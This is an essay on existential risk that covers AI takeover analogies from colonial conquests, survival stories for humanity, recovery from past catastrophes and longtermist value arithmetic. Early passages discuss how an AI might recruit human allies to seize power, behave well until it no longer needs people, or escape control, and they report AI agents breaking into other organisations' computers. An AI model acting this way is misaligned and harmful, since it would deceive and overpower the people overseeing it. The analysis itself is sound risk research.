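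These cases are good evidence that outnumbering an invader and fighting on home ground don't guarantee safety. They also show that an invader can use a society's own divisions and institutions against it. Pizarro arrived during a civil war, and once he had captured the emperor he could give orders through the existing chain of command. Cortés recruited peoples who resented Aztec rule, and by the end his local allies vastly outnumbered his Spaniards. An AI that wanted power might find plenty of people willing to help it against their rivals.

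But Cortés and Pizarro also had help from disease, which had nothing to do with cleverness. Steinhardt notes that disease killed more people than war did in the European colonisation of the Americas. The ocean had kept out the Black Death, but it had also kept out smallpox and measles, so hardly anyone had resistance when Europeans brought those diseases.

The essay's examples are also almost all successes. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida with much the same weapons as Cortés, and only four of them are known to have got out alive. Because the essay doesn't count expeditions like his, it can't show how often a small, better equipped force wins.

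None of the conquerors killed everyone, and most had good reason not to. The Spaniards wanted labour and silver, and the Normans wanted rents from English peasants. The British colonisation of Australia is the closest match to Soares's indifferent AI, because settlers mostly wanted land and had much less use for the people living on it. They killed many Aboriginal people and drove others from their land, and disease killed many more. Aboriginal people still survived, and close to a million Australians today are Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander.

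The conquests are therefore much stronger evidence that AI could take control than that it would kill everyone. The same is true of the essay's account of the East India Company, a trading firm that gradually came to rule much of the Indian subcontinent. The company needed living Indians to pay its taxes and serve in its army.

### Four ways humanity could survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, examines how humanity might survive AI. It starts from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to reject one of these premises, and the paper describes four ways to do so.

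| Survival story | Why humanity survives | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough | AI has improved quickly, and companies are spending heavily to improve it further |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Every country would have to agree, although each would gain by continuing |
| Alignment | Powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity | AI and people may want the same resources, and people plan to control AI |
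| Oversight | People can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | The more powerful the AI, the more reliable the safeguards must be |

Each story works like a layer of protection, so humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. To estimate the risk, Cappelen and colleagues ask how likely each layer is to work if the earlier ones have failed, and multiply the chances of failure. If each layer has an even chance of working, the result is

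0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%

If a catastrophe happens only when four independent safeguards all fail, the risk is 0.01% when each works 90% of the time and about 66% when each works only 10% of the time.

The philosophers argue that an optimist would need unreasonable confidence in these stories to rule out any significant risk. Whether that's true depends on what counts as significant. An optimist needs about 68% confidence in each story to estimate the risk at below 1%, and many people could reasonably have that much. An estimate below one in a million requires about 97%, which is much harder to defend for a technology that doesn't exist yet.

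An AI counts as extremely powerful only if it can threaten humanity's survival, so none of the four stories is about an extremely powerful AI that tries to kill everyone, meets no effective resistance and still fails because people are too scattered. Vermeer's obstacles therefore belong under technical plateau, as reasons to think that an AI would have to be very capable to count as extremely powerful.

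The estimate also covers more than extinction. Cappelen and colleagues count humanity as not surviving if its population falls drastically over thousands of years, or if AI becomes so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives. An AI could cause either without finding and killing the last few thousand survivors. Cappelen and colleagues also look ahead a few thousand years, so their method can't be used to check Hubinger's figure for the next decade.

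### Evidence that could settle the disagreement

In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. These incidents show that such systems can do real damage when safeguards are missing, but not that they could survive without people or kill a scattered population. The Los Angeles Times column blames human decisions, because OpenAI had deliberately switched off protections before its models attacked Hugging Face, and other developers seem to have left their systems unattended. This is a fair account of the causes, but it isn't very comforting, since people will go on making such mistakes with more capable systems. Scribner reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control.

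Someone who shares Vermeer's doubts should become more worried if an AI kept copies of itself running for months while its developers were trying to remove them, or if robots ran a power station or chip factory for a year without human repairs. If AI systems began to design drugs that worked almost at the first attempt, with little laboratory testing, the physical world would be less of an obstacle than Xing thinks.

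Someone who agrees with Soares should worry less if AI systems become far better at science but the things they design still need as many slow experiments as before. That would suggest that intelligence can't replace trial and error, and that an AI trying something new in the physical world would fail often enough for people to notice. They should also worry somewhat less if highly capable agents have many chances to escape human control over a period of years and don't take them. This would be weaker evidence, because Soares expects a capable AI to behave well until it no longer needs people.

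## Whether humanity recovered from past catastrophes, and would again

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom listed some of the worst disasters people have faced, including the Black Death, both world wars and AIDS. He wrote that, for humankind as a whole, even the worst of them were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He claimed that they had not settled the long-term fate of the species or significantly changed the total amount of human suffering or happiness.

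Historical evidence can at least partly test the claim about humanity's fate. The claim about the total is closer to a moral judgement, because it concerns how much an atrocity matters compared with everything else people have lived through. A reader can accept one claim and reject the other, since a massacre that had no effect on later centuries could still be among the greatest wrongs in history.

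### After the Black Death

How long Europe took to recover from the Black Death depends on whether one looks at its economy, population or institutions. During the Cold War, American military planners wanted to know what might follow a nuclear war, and the economist Jack Hirshleifer studied past disasters for the RAND Corporation to find out. *Disaster and Recovery* (Hirshleifer, 1966) examined Western Europe in the first decade after the plague and in the century that followed.

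Hirshleifer found that Western Europe recovered from the Black Death within ten years, without any fundamental breakdown of its economic or political systems. Over the next century, however, economic progress slowed or reversed. He thought that wars, a changing climate and repeated outbreaks of plague might explain part of this. He warned that planners could learn little directly about nuclear war from the fourteenth century, but concluded that a massive disaster does not have to end in social collapse or a downward economic spiral. One society's survival supports that conclusion, but does not show how likely collapse would be after another catastrophe.

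Europe's population took much longer to recover. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2022), a review, reports that the population in many places kept falling until about 1450, partly because the plague kept coming back. Cities recovered faster, and *Pandemics and cities*, by the same three economists, reports that they regained their earlier populations within two centuries on average.

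But cities grew again mainly because people moved in from the countryside, so a full city did not mean that Europe had replaced its dead. More than 1,300 English villages disappeared between 1350 and 1500. Some towns never regained their old size, including Winchester, which had 5,000 to 8,000 people before the plague and 3,000 in 1377. The figures for single cities are also uncertain. In a 2020 draft of their review, Jedwab and colleagues write in one place that Florence recovered in 30 years and in another that it took many centuries.

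Many survivors of the Black Death ended up better off than before, though not everywhere and not always at once. The real wages of English building workers fell by about 20% in the first two years, then rose until the middle of the fifteenth century, and fell again as the population grew. In Florence, unskilled workers' real wages rose by 87% between 1348 and 1350. In Spain, where labour had been scarce even before the plague, wages and income per person dropped steeply until the end of the fourteenth century. The richest tenth of Europeans owned 65% to 70% of all wealth before the plague and about half of it by 1450, but inequality grew again in the sixteenth century.

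Some institutions never returned to their earlier form after the Black Death. About half of English people were serfs in 1300, bound to a lord's land and owing him labour. By 1500 only a few thousand were, because lords competed for scarce workers and peasants left farms where conditions were bad. In Eastern Europe, landlords imposed or tightened serfdom after 1500, and it lasted into the nineteenth century. In Egypt, too few people remained to maintain the irrigation works the country depended on. Fields flooded, and some farmers turned to banditry, which made repairs even harder. Real wages in Cairo fell.

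Many Christians blamed Jews for the plague. At least 363 European cities had Jewish communities, and attackers killed or expelled about half of those communities. Jedwab and colleagues cite research by Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth, who found that places with plague-era massacres had more antisemitism six centuries later, including more votes for the Nazi party in the 1920s and more deportations to concentration camps. Voigtländer and Voth think the plague exposed a hatred that was already there, so their finding is better evidence that local attitudes can last for centuries than that the plague led to Nazism.

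The plague may also have changed the course of world history. According to The New York Review of Books, the historian David Herlihy argued that medieval Europe had too many people, too little land and widespread poverty, and might have stayed that way indefinitely. He said the plague "broke the Malthusian deadlock" because scarce workers could demand higher wages and employers had reason to save labour with new technology. Other scholars trace Europe's later lead over Asia and the Middle East partly to the plague.

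The Black Death may have helped to bring about the industrial world, which would make it more than a passing disturbance. But England, Poland and Egypt developed so differently after the plague that it cannot explain the outcome alone, and some other region might have industrialised anyway. The evidence does show that Europe did not simply return to its earlier path of development.

### After the Second World War

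Bombed cities often recovered quickly. The Fraser Institute's *Can Economies Recover Quickly from Disaster?* (2023) summarises Hirshleifer's account of Hamburg, where Allied raids in July and August 1943 destroyed about half the buildings and killed 40,000 people, less than 3% of the population at risk. Main-line trains were running again within a few days, and the central bank reopened on the seventh day. Within a few months the city had regained 80% of its former productivity.

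Germany as a whole had a harder time. In April 1947, the official food ration in the American and British zones fell to 1,040 calories a day, and people travelled hundreds of miles to barter furniture and old clothes for potatoes. Goods reappeared in shops almost overnight in June 1948, after the occupation authorities issued a new currency and the economist Ludwig Erhard began to abolish price controls. The Fraser Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, attributes the recovery to these reforms and to tax cuts. They surely helped, but large-scale American aid under the Marshall Plan began the same year. In a later article also called *Disaster and Recovery*, Hirshleifer notes that Germany and Japan were considerable economic powers again within ten years, and a decade later had overtaken some of the victors in important respects.

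Outside help was important in these recoveries. About half of Hamburg's survivors left the city and found shelter in other parts of Germany. West Germany and Japan could both get help from the United States, whose factories and farms the war had hardly touched. After a disaster that struck every continent, no undamaged country would be left to send food and machinery.

Industrial recovery also doesn't measure other kinds of loss. The world still has slightly fewer Jews than it had in 1939, and the Yiddish-speaking communities of Eastern Europe, with their schools, newspapers and theatres, never came back.

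Nuclear weapons were the war's most important legacy for humanity's survival. The United States began its bomb project because scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Bostrom writes that the arsenals America and the Soviet Union later built created a far greater existential risk than the first nuclear test had, with a "substantial probability" of all-out war. This is consistent with his claim that the Second World War did not determine humanity's fate, since no nuclear war has followed. But he judges events by their effect on humanity's long-term prospects, and by that standard the war cannot be minor, because it produced weapons that could end civilisation.

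One could argue that nuclear weapons would have been developed even without the Second World War. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, nine months before Germany invaded Poland. On that view, the war affected only when the bomb was built and who had it first. Those differences could still have mattered a great deal, because a peacetime project might have left governments more time to agree on controls, or might have given several rivals the bomb at once.

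### Peoples who did not recover

Humanity can recover from a disaster even if some of its peoples do not. After 1492, disease, conquest and forced labour devastated the peoples of the Americas. Estimates of their population before then range from under 10 million to more than 100 million, so the share of humanity killed is even less certain than for the Black Death. Many historians think the Indigenous population fell by as much as 90% over the next century or two.

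The total population of the Americas has recovered completely, to about a billion, but most of these people descend at least partly from settlers or enslaved Africans. Some of the original peoples disappeared entirely. Shanawdithit, the last known member of the Beothuk of Newfoundland, died in 1829. Bostrom gives the annihilation of several Native American nations as an example of a terminal catastrophe on a local scale.

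Other Indigenous peoples survived and have their own view of what a catastrophe is. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory* by Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, quotes the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who points out that colonised peoples have already endured much of what others now dread from climate change, including ecosystem collapse, forced relocation and cultural disintegration. Their survival shows that communities can outlast extreme losses, but many have never regained the land, languages or numbers they had before.

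### Whether a smaller disaster could change the long-term future

The philosopher Nick Beckstead, then working on the Open Philanthropy Project, argued in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015) that catastrophes short of extinction deserve attention as well as extinction itself, even from someone who judges them only by their effect on the far future. He called a chain of events that kills hundreds of millions of people a "level 1" event, and one that kills everyone a "level 2" event. He was challenging some people who care most about the far future and want to concentrate on preventing extinction, because they expect humanity to recover from anything less.

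He began by noting how little is known about why science, technology and living standards have advanced faster in the past few centuries than ever before. Scholars disagree about the causes. The historian David Christian told him that some form of industrialisation was practically inevitable once a species could pass large amounts of knowledge from one generation to the next. In support, Christian pointed to four regions that had little contact with one another and still developed along similar lines, though at different speeds. The economic historian Joel Mokyr thinks instead that industrialisation required an unusual scientific culture, which arose in Europe, and that without it no country would ever have developed computers or antibiotics.

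Christian's view implies that the survivors of a great disaster would probably return to industrial life eventually, while Mokyr's implies that a disaster that destroyed the scientific culture might end progress permanently. Beckstead compares humanity to a young tree whose caretaker knows almost nothing about trees. The caretaker could not be confident that cutting off 40% of the tree's branches would not affect its eventual height.

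Beckstead also describes how the damage from a catastrophe might last. Scientists learn much of their craft by working beside other scientists, in a fairly small number of places. If a disaster hit those places hardest, research might stall for decades or longer. Another catastrophe could then strike while humanity was weak, or people could burn the remaining fossil fuels before they found a substitute. An authoritarian government might take power and use advanced technology to keep that power permanently. He adds that AI would be more dangerous if less careful people built it in a more violent world.

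A catastrophe might also do some good, by frightening people into preparing for worse ones or by giving them more time before dangerous technologies arrive. Beckstead doubts that this would outweigh the harm, though he admits he cannot fully justify that judgement. He notes that the 1918 influenza has made people think about pandemics but not about nuclear weapons. One reader, Sören Mindermann, replied that governments might learn to cooperate better after a disaster caused by a failure to cooperate. Beckstead answered that such failures had already caused many wars, which had done little to prepare governments for climate change.

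Beckstead wrote that past disasters mostly did not seem to have endangered the progress of civilisation, but he found little reassurance in the historical record. Most of the disasters he considered had killed less than 5% of humanity, and the Black Death came before modern progress began, so it could not have interrupted that progress. He still thought full recovery from a level 1 event "significantly more likely than not".

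Jim Terry called that last remark "wild speculation", because nobody can know how history would have gone otherwise. He half-jokingly suggested that without the Plague of Justinian, people might already be settling Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system. He also thinks the Mongol conquests may explain why the Muslim world lost its lead in learning. The Mongols sacked Baghdad in 1258 and destroyed its great library, the House of Wisdom. He adds that the fall of the Western Roman Empire set back technology without an especially high death toll.

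Terry's death tolls are less convincing. He estimates that the Mongol conquests killed 20% to 25% of humanity, more than twice Steinhardt's figure, and that the Plague of Justinian killed 10% to 25%, far above Fabiano's. But his main objection does not depend on those numbers. If he is right about Baghdad, disasters that left most of humanity alive have already changed the long-term future. That would strengthen Beckstead's conclusion, though it would contradict part of his evidence.

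The same objection limits what Terry and Bostrom can claim, since neither can know how history would have gone without these disasters. Humanity survived all of them and later made rapid progress, but without them that progress might have come sooner, more safely, or not at all.

Disasters can also cause one another, which makes it harder to judge their effects separately. Another of Beckstead's readers, Colin Rust, noted that the First World War arguably led to the Second and worsened the 1918 influenza. He also recalled that, by some measures, world trade did not regain its pre-1914 level until the 1990s.

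### Losing 10%, 50% or 99% of people today

The table shows how many people would survive three possible disasters today, and roughly when the world last had that many inhabitants.

| Share killed | Survivors | When the world last had that many people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.5 billion | About 2016 |
| 50% | 4.2 billion | About 1976 |
| 99% | 83 million | Roughly 3,000 years ago |

Matching a loss to the year when the population was last that small can make the smaller losses look too easy to survive. The world of 1976 had about half as many people as today, and it had computers, vaccines and nuclear power, but it had not just lost half its population. Recovery would also depend on the cause of the deaths. If a disease killed 10% of people fairly evenly across the world, farms, factories and most skilled workers would remain, and the record after the Black Death suggests that production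 could recover within years. A nuclear war that killed the same number might also wreck ports and governments and darken the sky enough to ruin harvests, causing many more people to starve.

No worldwide disaster on record has killed half of humanity. Parts of Europe may have lost half their people to the plague, but only about a tenth of Europeans lived in towns, and most of the others could grow food. Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, thinks this ability is a crucial difference between past societies and ours, as he explains in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). In an interview published as *'Self-termination is most likely'*, he says that past collapses were regional and often good for most people. After the fall of Rome, for example, he says people grew taller and healthier. Survivors could go back to farming or foraging, which most people could not do today. Elites also tend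 to fight for their position during a collapse, and some of them now have nuclear weapons.

Kemp therefore expects the next collapse to be different. He writes that the fall of a Goliath was usually temporary and "a liberation", but that in future it "threatens to be permanent" (reprinted from his book in Bacchus 2026, *Thought for Today*). His account of Rome conflicts with Terry's, but both could be partly right, because farmers may eat better after an empire falls while its engineers and libraries disappear. *The People's History of Collapse*, a review of Kemp's book, explains that the losses are easier to see because historians have relied on records left by emperors, nobles and other literate people, who had the most to lose.

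Kemp may underestimate how many people could still feed themselves. About a quarter of the world's workers farm, so hundreds of millions of people know how to grow food. But many of them rely on fertiliser, fuel and seed from elsewhere, and their harvests would shrink if trade stopped. A collapse could therefore be much worse for city dwellers than Rome's was, and humanity could still recover.

Luisa Rodriguez, the researcher who has studied this question most closely, thinks that even losing 99% of the population would probably not lead to extinction soon afterwards. Her *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* examines whether the survivors of a collapse would die out within decades. She calls her work a first step and not a final answer. 80,000 Hours interviewed her in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill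 us all*.

One reason for optimism is that survivors would probably live in many separate groups. Suppose that only 800 groups remain and each has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is

0.99⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.03%

or about 1 in 3,000, even though almost every group fails. But their fates might not be independent. If there were also a 10% chance of a long winter that killed every group at once, the risk of extinction would be just over 10%, however many groups there were.

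Humanity could also survive a catastrophe without recovering from it. Bostrom notes that people reduced to stone-age conditions might be no harder to wipe out than other animals. William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that survivors would probably rebuild, because they would inherit domesticated crops, tools to copy and libraries, but he worries that earlier generations will have used up the coal that is easiest to mine. No industrial society has lost most of its people, so there is no close precedent to support either his optimism or Kemp's pessimism.

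### What doubts about recovery do to the special weight of extinction

Parfit's ranking of extinction far above the death of 99% of people assumes that the survivors would rebuild. If they might not, part of what makes extinction so terrible also applies to smaller disasters. The chance of losing most of the future is then

chance of extinction + (chance of a survivable disaster × chance that survivors never recover)

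Survivable disasters threaten the long-term future as much as extinction does when the chance of never recovering from one equals the chance of extinction divided by the chance of a survivable disaster. Steinhardt's rule implies nine disasters that kill between 10% and 100% of humanity for every one that kills everyone, so the two threats are equal if survivors fail to recover one time in nine, or about 11%. The actual failure rate may be lower, because more than half of those nine disasters would kill less than a fifth of humanity.

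AI is a partial exception. Beckstead thought it the most plausible case in which extinction might be about as likely as a smaller catastrophe. The superforecasters' medians in the 2022 tournament implied that an AI catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity but left survivors was about four and a half times as likely as extinction from AI. On those figures, failed recovery would be as likely as extinction if survivors failed to recover about 22% of the time. With the experts' medians, the figure is 33%.

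Recovery might also be harder after an AI catastrophe. The plague eventually receded, and survivors in Europe inherited land and tools. Survivors in the Americas had to live beside powerful colonists who kept the land. People who survived an attack by AI systems would be in a similar position to those in the Americas if the systems were still running and competing for the same resources. If the systems had failed or people had shut them down, the prospects might be closer to those of Europe after the plague.

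Carl Shulman agreed with Beckstead that, in total, survivable disasters endanger the far future about as much as extinction does. But he suspected that extra work on the very worst cases, such as nuclear winter, could achieve more, because governments pay those cases even less attention. Beckstead replied that both kinds of danger seemed about equally neglected.

### Whether the word "ripples" belittles atrocity

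Bostrom's claim about the total is easy to defend as arithmetic. By a common estimate, about 117 billion people have ever lived. The 70 million deaths in the Second World War are 0.06% of that number, and even the deaths of everyone alive today would be only about 7%. But almost any event looks small compared with the whole of human history, and this is no reason to care less about that event.

Critics object to the attitude they find in the comparison. The philosopher Émile Torres put this objection in the title of a book, *Were the Great Tragedies of History "Mere Ripples"?*. Torres also attacked a later paper in which Bostrom described a recoverable disaster as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". One reader of the book thought its most important warning was that people might use the overwhelming importance of the future to justify atrocities.

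In *Endgame Philosophy*, Schuster and Woods accuse Bostrom of "obvious callousness". They single out a 2013 paper in which he showed a graph of world population since 1900 and remarked that the 1918 influenza, the two world wars and the Holocaust "scarcely register". They think this turns humanity into a data point and hides the people who died. The objection has force, since a similar graph of the population of the Americas would not show the end of the Beothuk.

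Schuster and Woods also argue that genocide meets Bostrom's definition of an existential risk. They say that people who commit genocide want to remove a way of being human from the Earth for ever, and that this permanently limits what humanity can become. They cite Hannah Arendt, who described the concentration camps as laboratories for changing human nature. Bostrom had complained that a database held 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. When Schuster and Woods ran a similar search in 2020, they found 100 papers on human extinction and 7,166 on genocide. They say that researchers on existential risk have largely ignored the work on genocide.

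Bostrom's grid already reflects part of Schuster and Woods's point, because it puts genocide in the same "terminal" column as extinction. But if his definition of existential risk covered every genocide, we would need another term for human extinction. Schuster and Woods are more convincing when they say that people who study extinction could learn from research on genocide how human beings come to plan the destruction of others.

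Bostrom's defenders reply that ranking losses does not excuse any of them. A historian can write that the Second World War killed more people than the First without making light of the First. In *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, Avital Balwit points out that Torres quoted Bostrom's line about a small misstep but left out the next one, in which Bostrom suggests that perhaps we should simply regard both the collapse of civilisation and an existential catastrophe as unimaginably bad.

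This is a good answer to the charge that he thinks atrocities are trivial, though he could have chosen a kinder word than "ripples". It is a weaker answer to the worry about how people might use the ranking. Someone who believes that extinction is vastly worse than a massacre could conclude that a massacre is justified if it makes the future slightly safer. To rule that out, they would also have to believe that nobody may do certain things to people, however much good might follow. Haydn Belfield, in *Response to Torres' The Case Against Longtermism*, accepts that many of the criticisms of Bostrom "strike true", but argues that newer versions of the view, especially Toby Ord's in *The Precipice*, do not face the same problems.

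Nobody can be sure that a war or a genocide will leave the long-term future unharmed, so even someone who cared only about that future would be taking a serious risk by treating one as an acceptable trade-off.

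## How much the loss of the future weighs

Estimates of how many people could still be born range from about 100 trillion to 10⁵². If future people count morally, even the lowest estimate would make extinction far worse than any past catastrophe. Sagan assumed that they do, but defenders of the person-affecting view disagree. Someone who shares Sagan's assumption can still doubt that so many people will live, or that their lives would be good.

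### How many people could live

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom starts with the Earth alone. He assumes that it stays habitable for another billion years and that at least a billion people can live on it at a time. With lives of about 100 years, that gives

1 billion years × 1 billion people ÷ 100 years = 10¹⁶ lives

Bostrom gets far larger numbers by supposing that people settle other star systems. The part of the universe they could reach would have room for at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life. If most minds ran on computers instead, the figure would be at least 10⁵⁴ years, or 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. This last estimate builds on a 2003 paper of his. The figures describe what a very advanced civilisation could achieve, and Bostrom does not predict that any will.

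*How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry, 2021) tries to estimate how many people we should expect to live in the future. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) uses Newberry's scenarios to argue that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions today.

| Where people live | Centuries | Lives per century | Total lives |
|---|---|---|---|
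| Earth | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, with digital minds | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital minds | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

The first row assumes that humanity lasts about a million years, like a typical mammal species, with a population close to the 11 billion that the United Nations projects for 2100. This estimate could be too high, because richer societies have fewer children and the population may shrink after 2100. For the Solar System, Newberry multiplies the Earth's population by two billion, since the Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. The Milky Way rows assume that civilisation lasts until new stars stop forming, about ten trillion years from now.

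The rows with digital minds count conscious machines as people. Extinction through AI might not prevent those lives, because the machines that replaced humanity could create conscious minds.

The expected number of future people depends almost entirely on the largest scenarios. A 50% chance that nobody else will ever be born only halves it, but a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds at least 10³² people. Newberry's overall estimate is about 10³⁰, so a 0.01% chance can change the estimate a hundredfold.

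One can reach 100 trillion without leaving the Earth or assuming that humanity will probably last long. Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper gets there from a 0.1% chance of surviving for a billion years, with ten billion lives a century:

0.001 × 10 million centuries × 10 billion = 100 trillion

### If every century is as dangerous as this one

Toby Ord puts the total risk of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. The philosopher David Thorstad shows in *High risk, low reward* how little future humanity could expect if the risk stayed that high in every century after that.

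Suppose that every century carries the same chance *r* of extinction, and that humanity gets another century only if it survives the present one. Let *E* be the number of further centuries to expect. With a chance of 1 − *r*, humanity survives this century, gains one more, and then has the same prospects as before. So

*E* = (1 − *r*) × (1 + *E*)

and therefore

*E* = (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

When *r* is one in six, *E* is 5. At 8.3 billion lives a century, about 42 billion people are still to come, instead of 100 trillion.

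Now suppose that a government cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves all later risks as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving it brings one more century and the *E* centuries expected after that, and 1 + *E* equals 1 ÷ *r*. The government has therefore gained

*f* × *r* × (1 ÷ *r*) = *f* centuries

If every century carries the same risk, halving this century's risk is worth half a century of the future, and removing it completely is worth only one century, because the next century is still as dangerous. The level of risk doesn't change this result, since a more dangerous world has more risk to remove but less future to protect. Halving a 20% risk is therefore worth no more than halving a 2% risk.

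Thorstad concludes that a high estimate of the danger weakens the claim that reducing it has astronomical value, although people usually treat such an estimate as a reason to spend more on reducing it. Reducing the danger can still be very valuable. Cutting the risk by a tenth would be worth a tenth of a century, or 830 million lives at today's population. But a donation that cut it by a trillionth would be worth less than a hundredth of a life, and Thorstad thinks lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

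He then makes the assumptions more generous by allowing that future centuries might be worth more than ours, because more people live in them or live better. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, measured in centuries like the present one. Value could grow with the cube of time if people spread through space in every direction at a steady speed.

| Value of later centuries | 20% risk per century | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
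|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Grows in proportion to time | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Grows with the square of time | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 | 5 million |
| Grows with the cube of time | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million | 75 billion |

Growth produces enormous values only where the risk is already low. Reducing the risk in every future century at once doesn't change this much. If the risk is 20% per century and every century has the same value, permanently cutting it by a tenth is worth about half a century, and permanently cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries.

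### If the danger passes

Many people who think the risk is currently high expect it to fall. Sagan wrote of a "time of perils", in which a civilisation has the power to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control that power. If humanity gets through this period, it might be safe for a very long time, and preventing extinction now would save that whole long future.

The reply works if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. With a 20% risk in each of the next two centuries and 0.1% a century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the later risk is 0.01%, the same cut is worth 160. But if the dangerous period lasts for 50 centuries, the value drops to a tenth of a century, because humanity will almost certainly die out before the period ends. Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. They should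 do all they can to survive if the danger lasts for a weekend, but would do better to enjoy the days they have if it lasts for a year.

He is unconvinced by the reasons for expecting the dangerous period to be short. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but they say little about how that would reduce the risk so much. Greater unity between nations, for example, might lead governments to consider everyone's safety and not just their own citizens'. But several countries contain at least 5% of the world's people, so for them this would multiply the number of people considered by 20 at most, a much smaller change than the reply requires.

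Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that people should spend more on safety as they get richer, because another purchase adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the reply, but objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, while the risks from AI and engineered diseases come mainly from new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system that can push asteroids away from the Earth could push them towards it. Aschenbrenner's result also requires societies to spend their money in the best way, but each country would rather let others pay.

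Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but natural dangers make up a tiny part of Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential risk. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop an AI able to take control of the Earth.

He leaves out the important possibility that a powerful AI under human control might end the dangerous period by helping people prevent other catastrophes. Someone who fears AI because it could be so powerful has more reason than most to think that later centuries will be unlike this one.

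The reply also doesn't require certainty that the danger will pass. Newberry argues that to expect a short future, a person would need implausibly high confidence in an early catastrophe relative to lasting safety. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that the dangerous period lasts two centuries and that the risk then falls to one in ten million a century. Even if the other 99% counted for nothing, cutting today's 20% risk by a tenth would be worth about 1,600 centuries. This is a strong answer to Thorstad, but the result depends on the 1%, which is a guess about a world nobody has seen. If the chance were one in 100,000, the same cut would be worth 1.6 centuries.

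### Whether the future would be good

A longer future is worth more only if it is good on balance. In *Would extinction be so bad?* (2021), the philosopher Roger Crisp asks whether you should deflect an asteroid that would end all life on Earth. He points out that survival would bring immense suffering, for people and for the animals that vastly outnumber them. He borrows a test from the philosopher C. I. Lewis, in which you imagine living through every painful and pleasant experience that would ever occur if the asteroid missed. Crisp says he wouldn't choose to live through them all.

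Nobody can really imagine trillions of lives, so we may learn little from the test. Crisp's other argument involves only one hour of torture by electric shock. He thinks it reasonable to believe that no amount of happiness could make up for that hour. If that is right, immediate extinction would be the best outcome, since the future is bound to contain more torture.

Everyday choices count against this view. A driver who visits a friend accepts a very small chance of burning to death in a crash, which would make no sense if extreme pain outweighed any number of pleasant visits. Crisp could answer that drivers don't think clearly about such pain, because even people who have suffered it struggle to remember or describe it. He could also say that drivers accept the risk for themselves, while torture victims don't. He claims only that extinction might be good and that people should study the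 question more carefully.

In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Pettigrew (2022) reaches a more disturbing conclusion without assuming that the future will probably be bad. He measures value in years of extraordinarily happy life and imagines a donation to a "Happy Future Fund". The last column shows how the donation would change each probability, in chances out of ten billion.

| Future | Value | Probability | Change |
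|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in a million | +3 |
| Long and mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹³ | About 99.9% | +2 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁶ | 1 in 1,000 | −6 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in a billion | +1 |

The donation slightly raises the chance of a miserable future because an effort to make the future long and happy may make it long but not happy. On average it still adds about two billion happy years, so anyone who simply maximises expected value should give.

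Pettigrew thinks it can be rational to be more cautious than that. A birdwatcher might rather see 49 new species for certain than take an even chance of seeing 100 or none, although the gamble averages 50. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory allows for this by giving extra weight to the worst outcomes. In one version, a cautious person takes the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome and raises it to the power 1.5.

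That cuts the weight of the long happy future from one in a million to one in a billion, and raises the weight of the miserable future from one in a billion to 1.5 in a billion. The small extra chance of misery then counts about 330 times as much as the extra chance of happiness. The cautious donor should therefore keep the money or, better, give it to an imaginary "Quiet End Foundation" working for a peaceful and painless end to humanity. With Pettigrew's numbers, any power above about 1.08 gives the same ranking, and a birdwatcher who would take 47 species over the gamble is already that cautious.

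He also argues that even bold people should choose this way when others could be harmed. If three of eight climbers roped together want to turn back from a dangerous slope and the other five would go on, he thinks the leader should turn back. Most people dislike risk, so someone choosing for all of humanity should give their caution extra weight.

Pettigrew calls the conclusion unsettling and looks for ways to avoid it:

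- Great art and knowledge might add value to a happy future, with nothing equally bad to subtract from a miserable one. He allows that this could reverse the ranking if they add enough.
- Humanity's existence might be good in itself. He doubts this, because he thinks humanity is valuable for what it could do, and in the miserable future it never does it.
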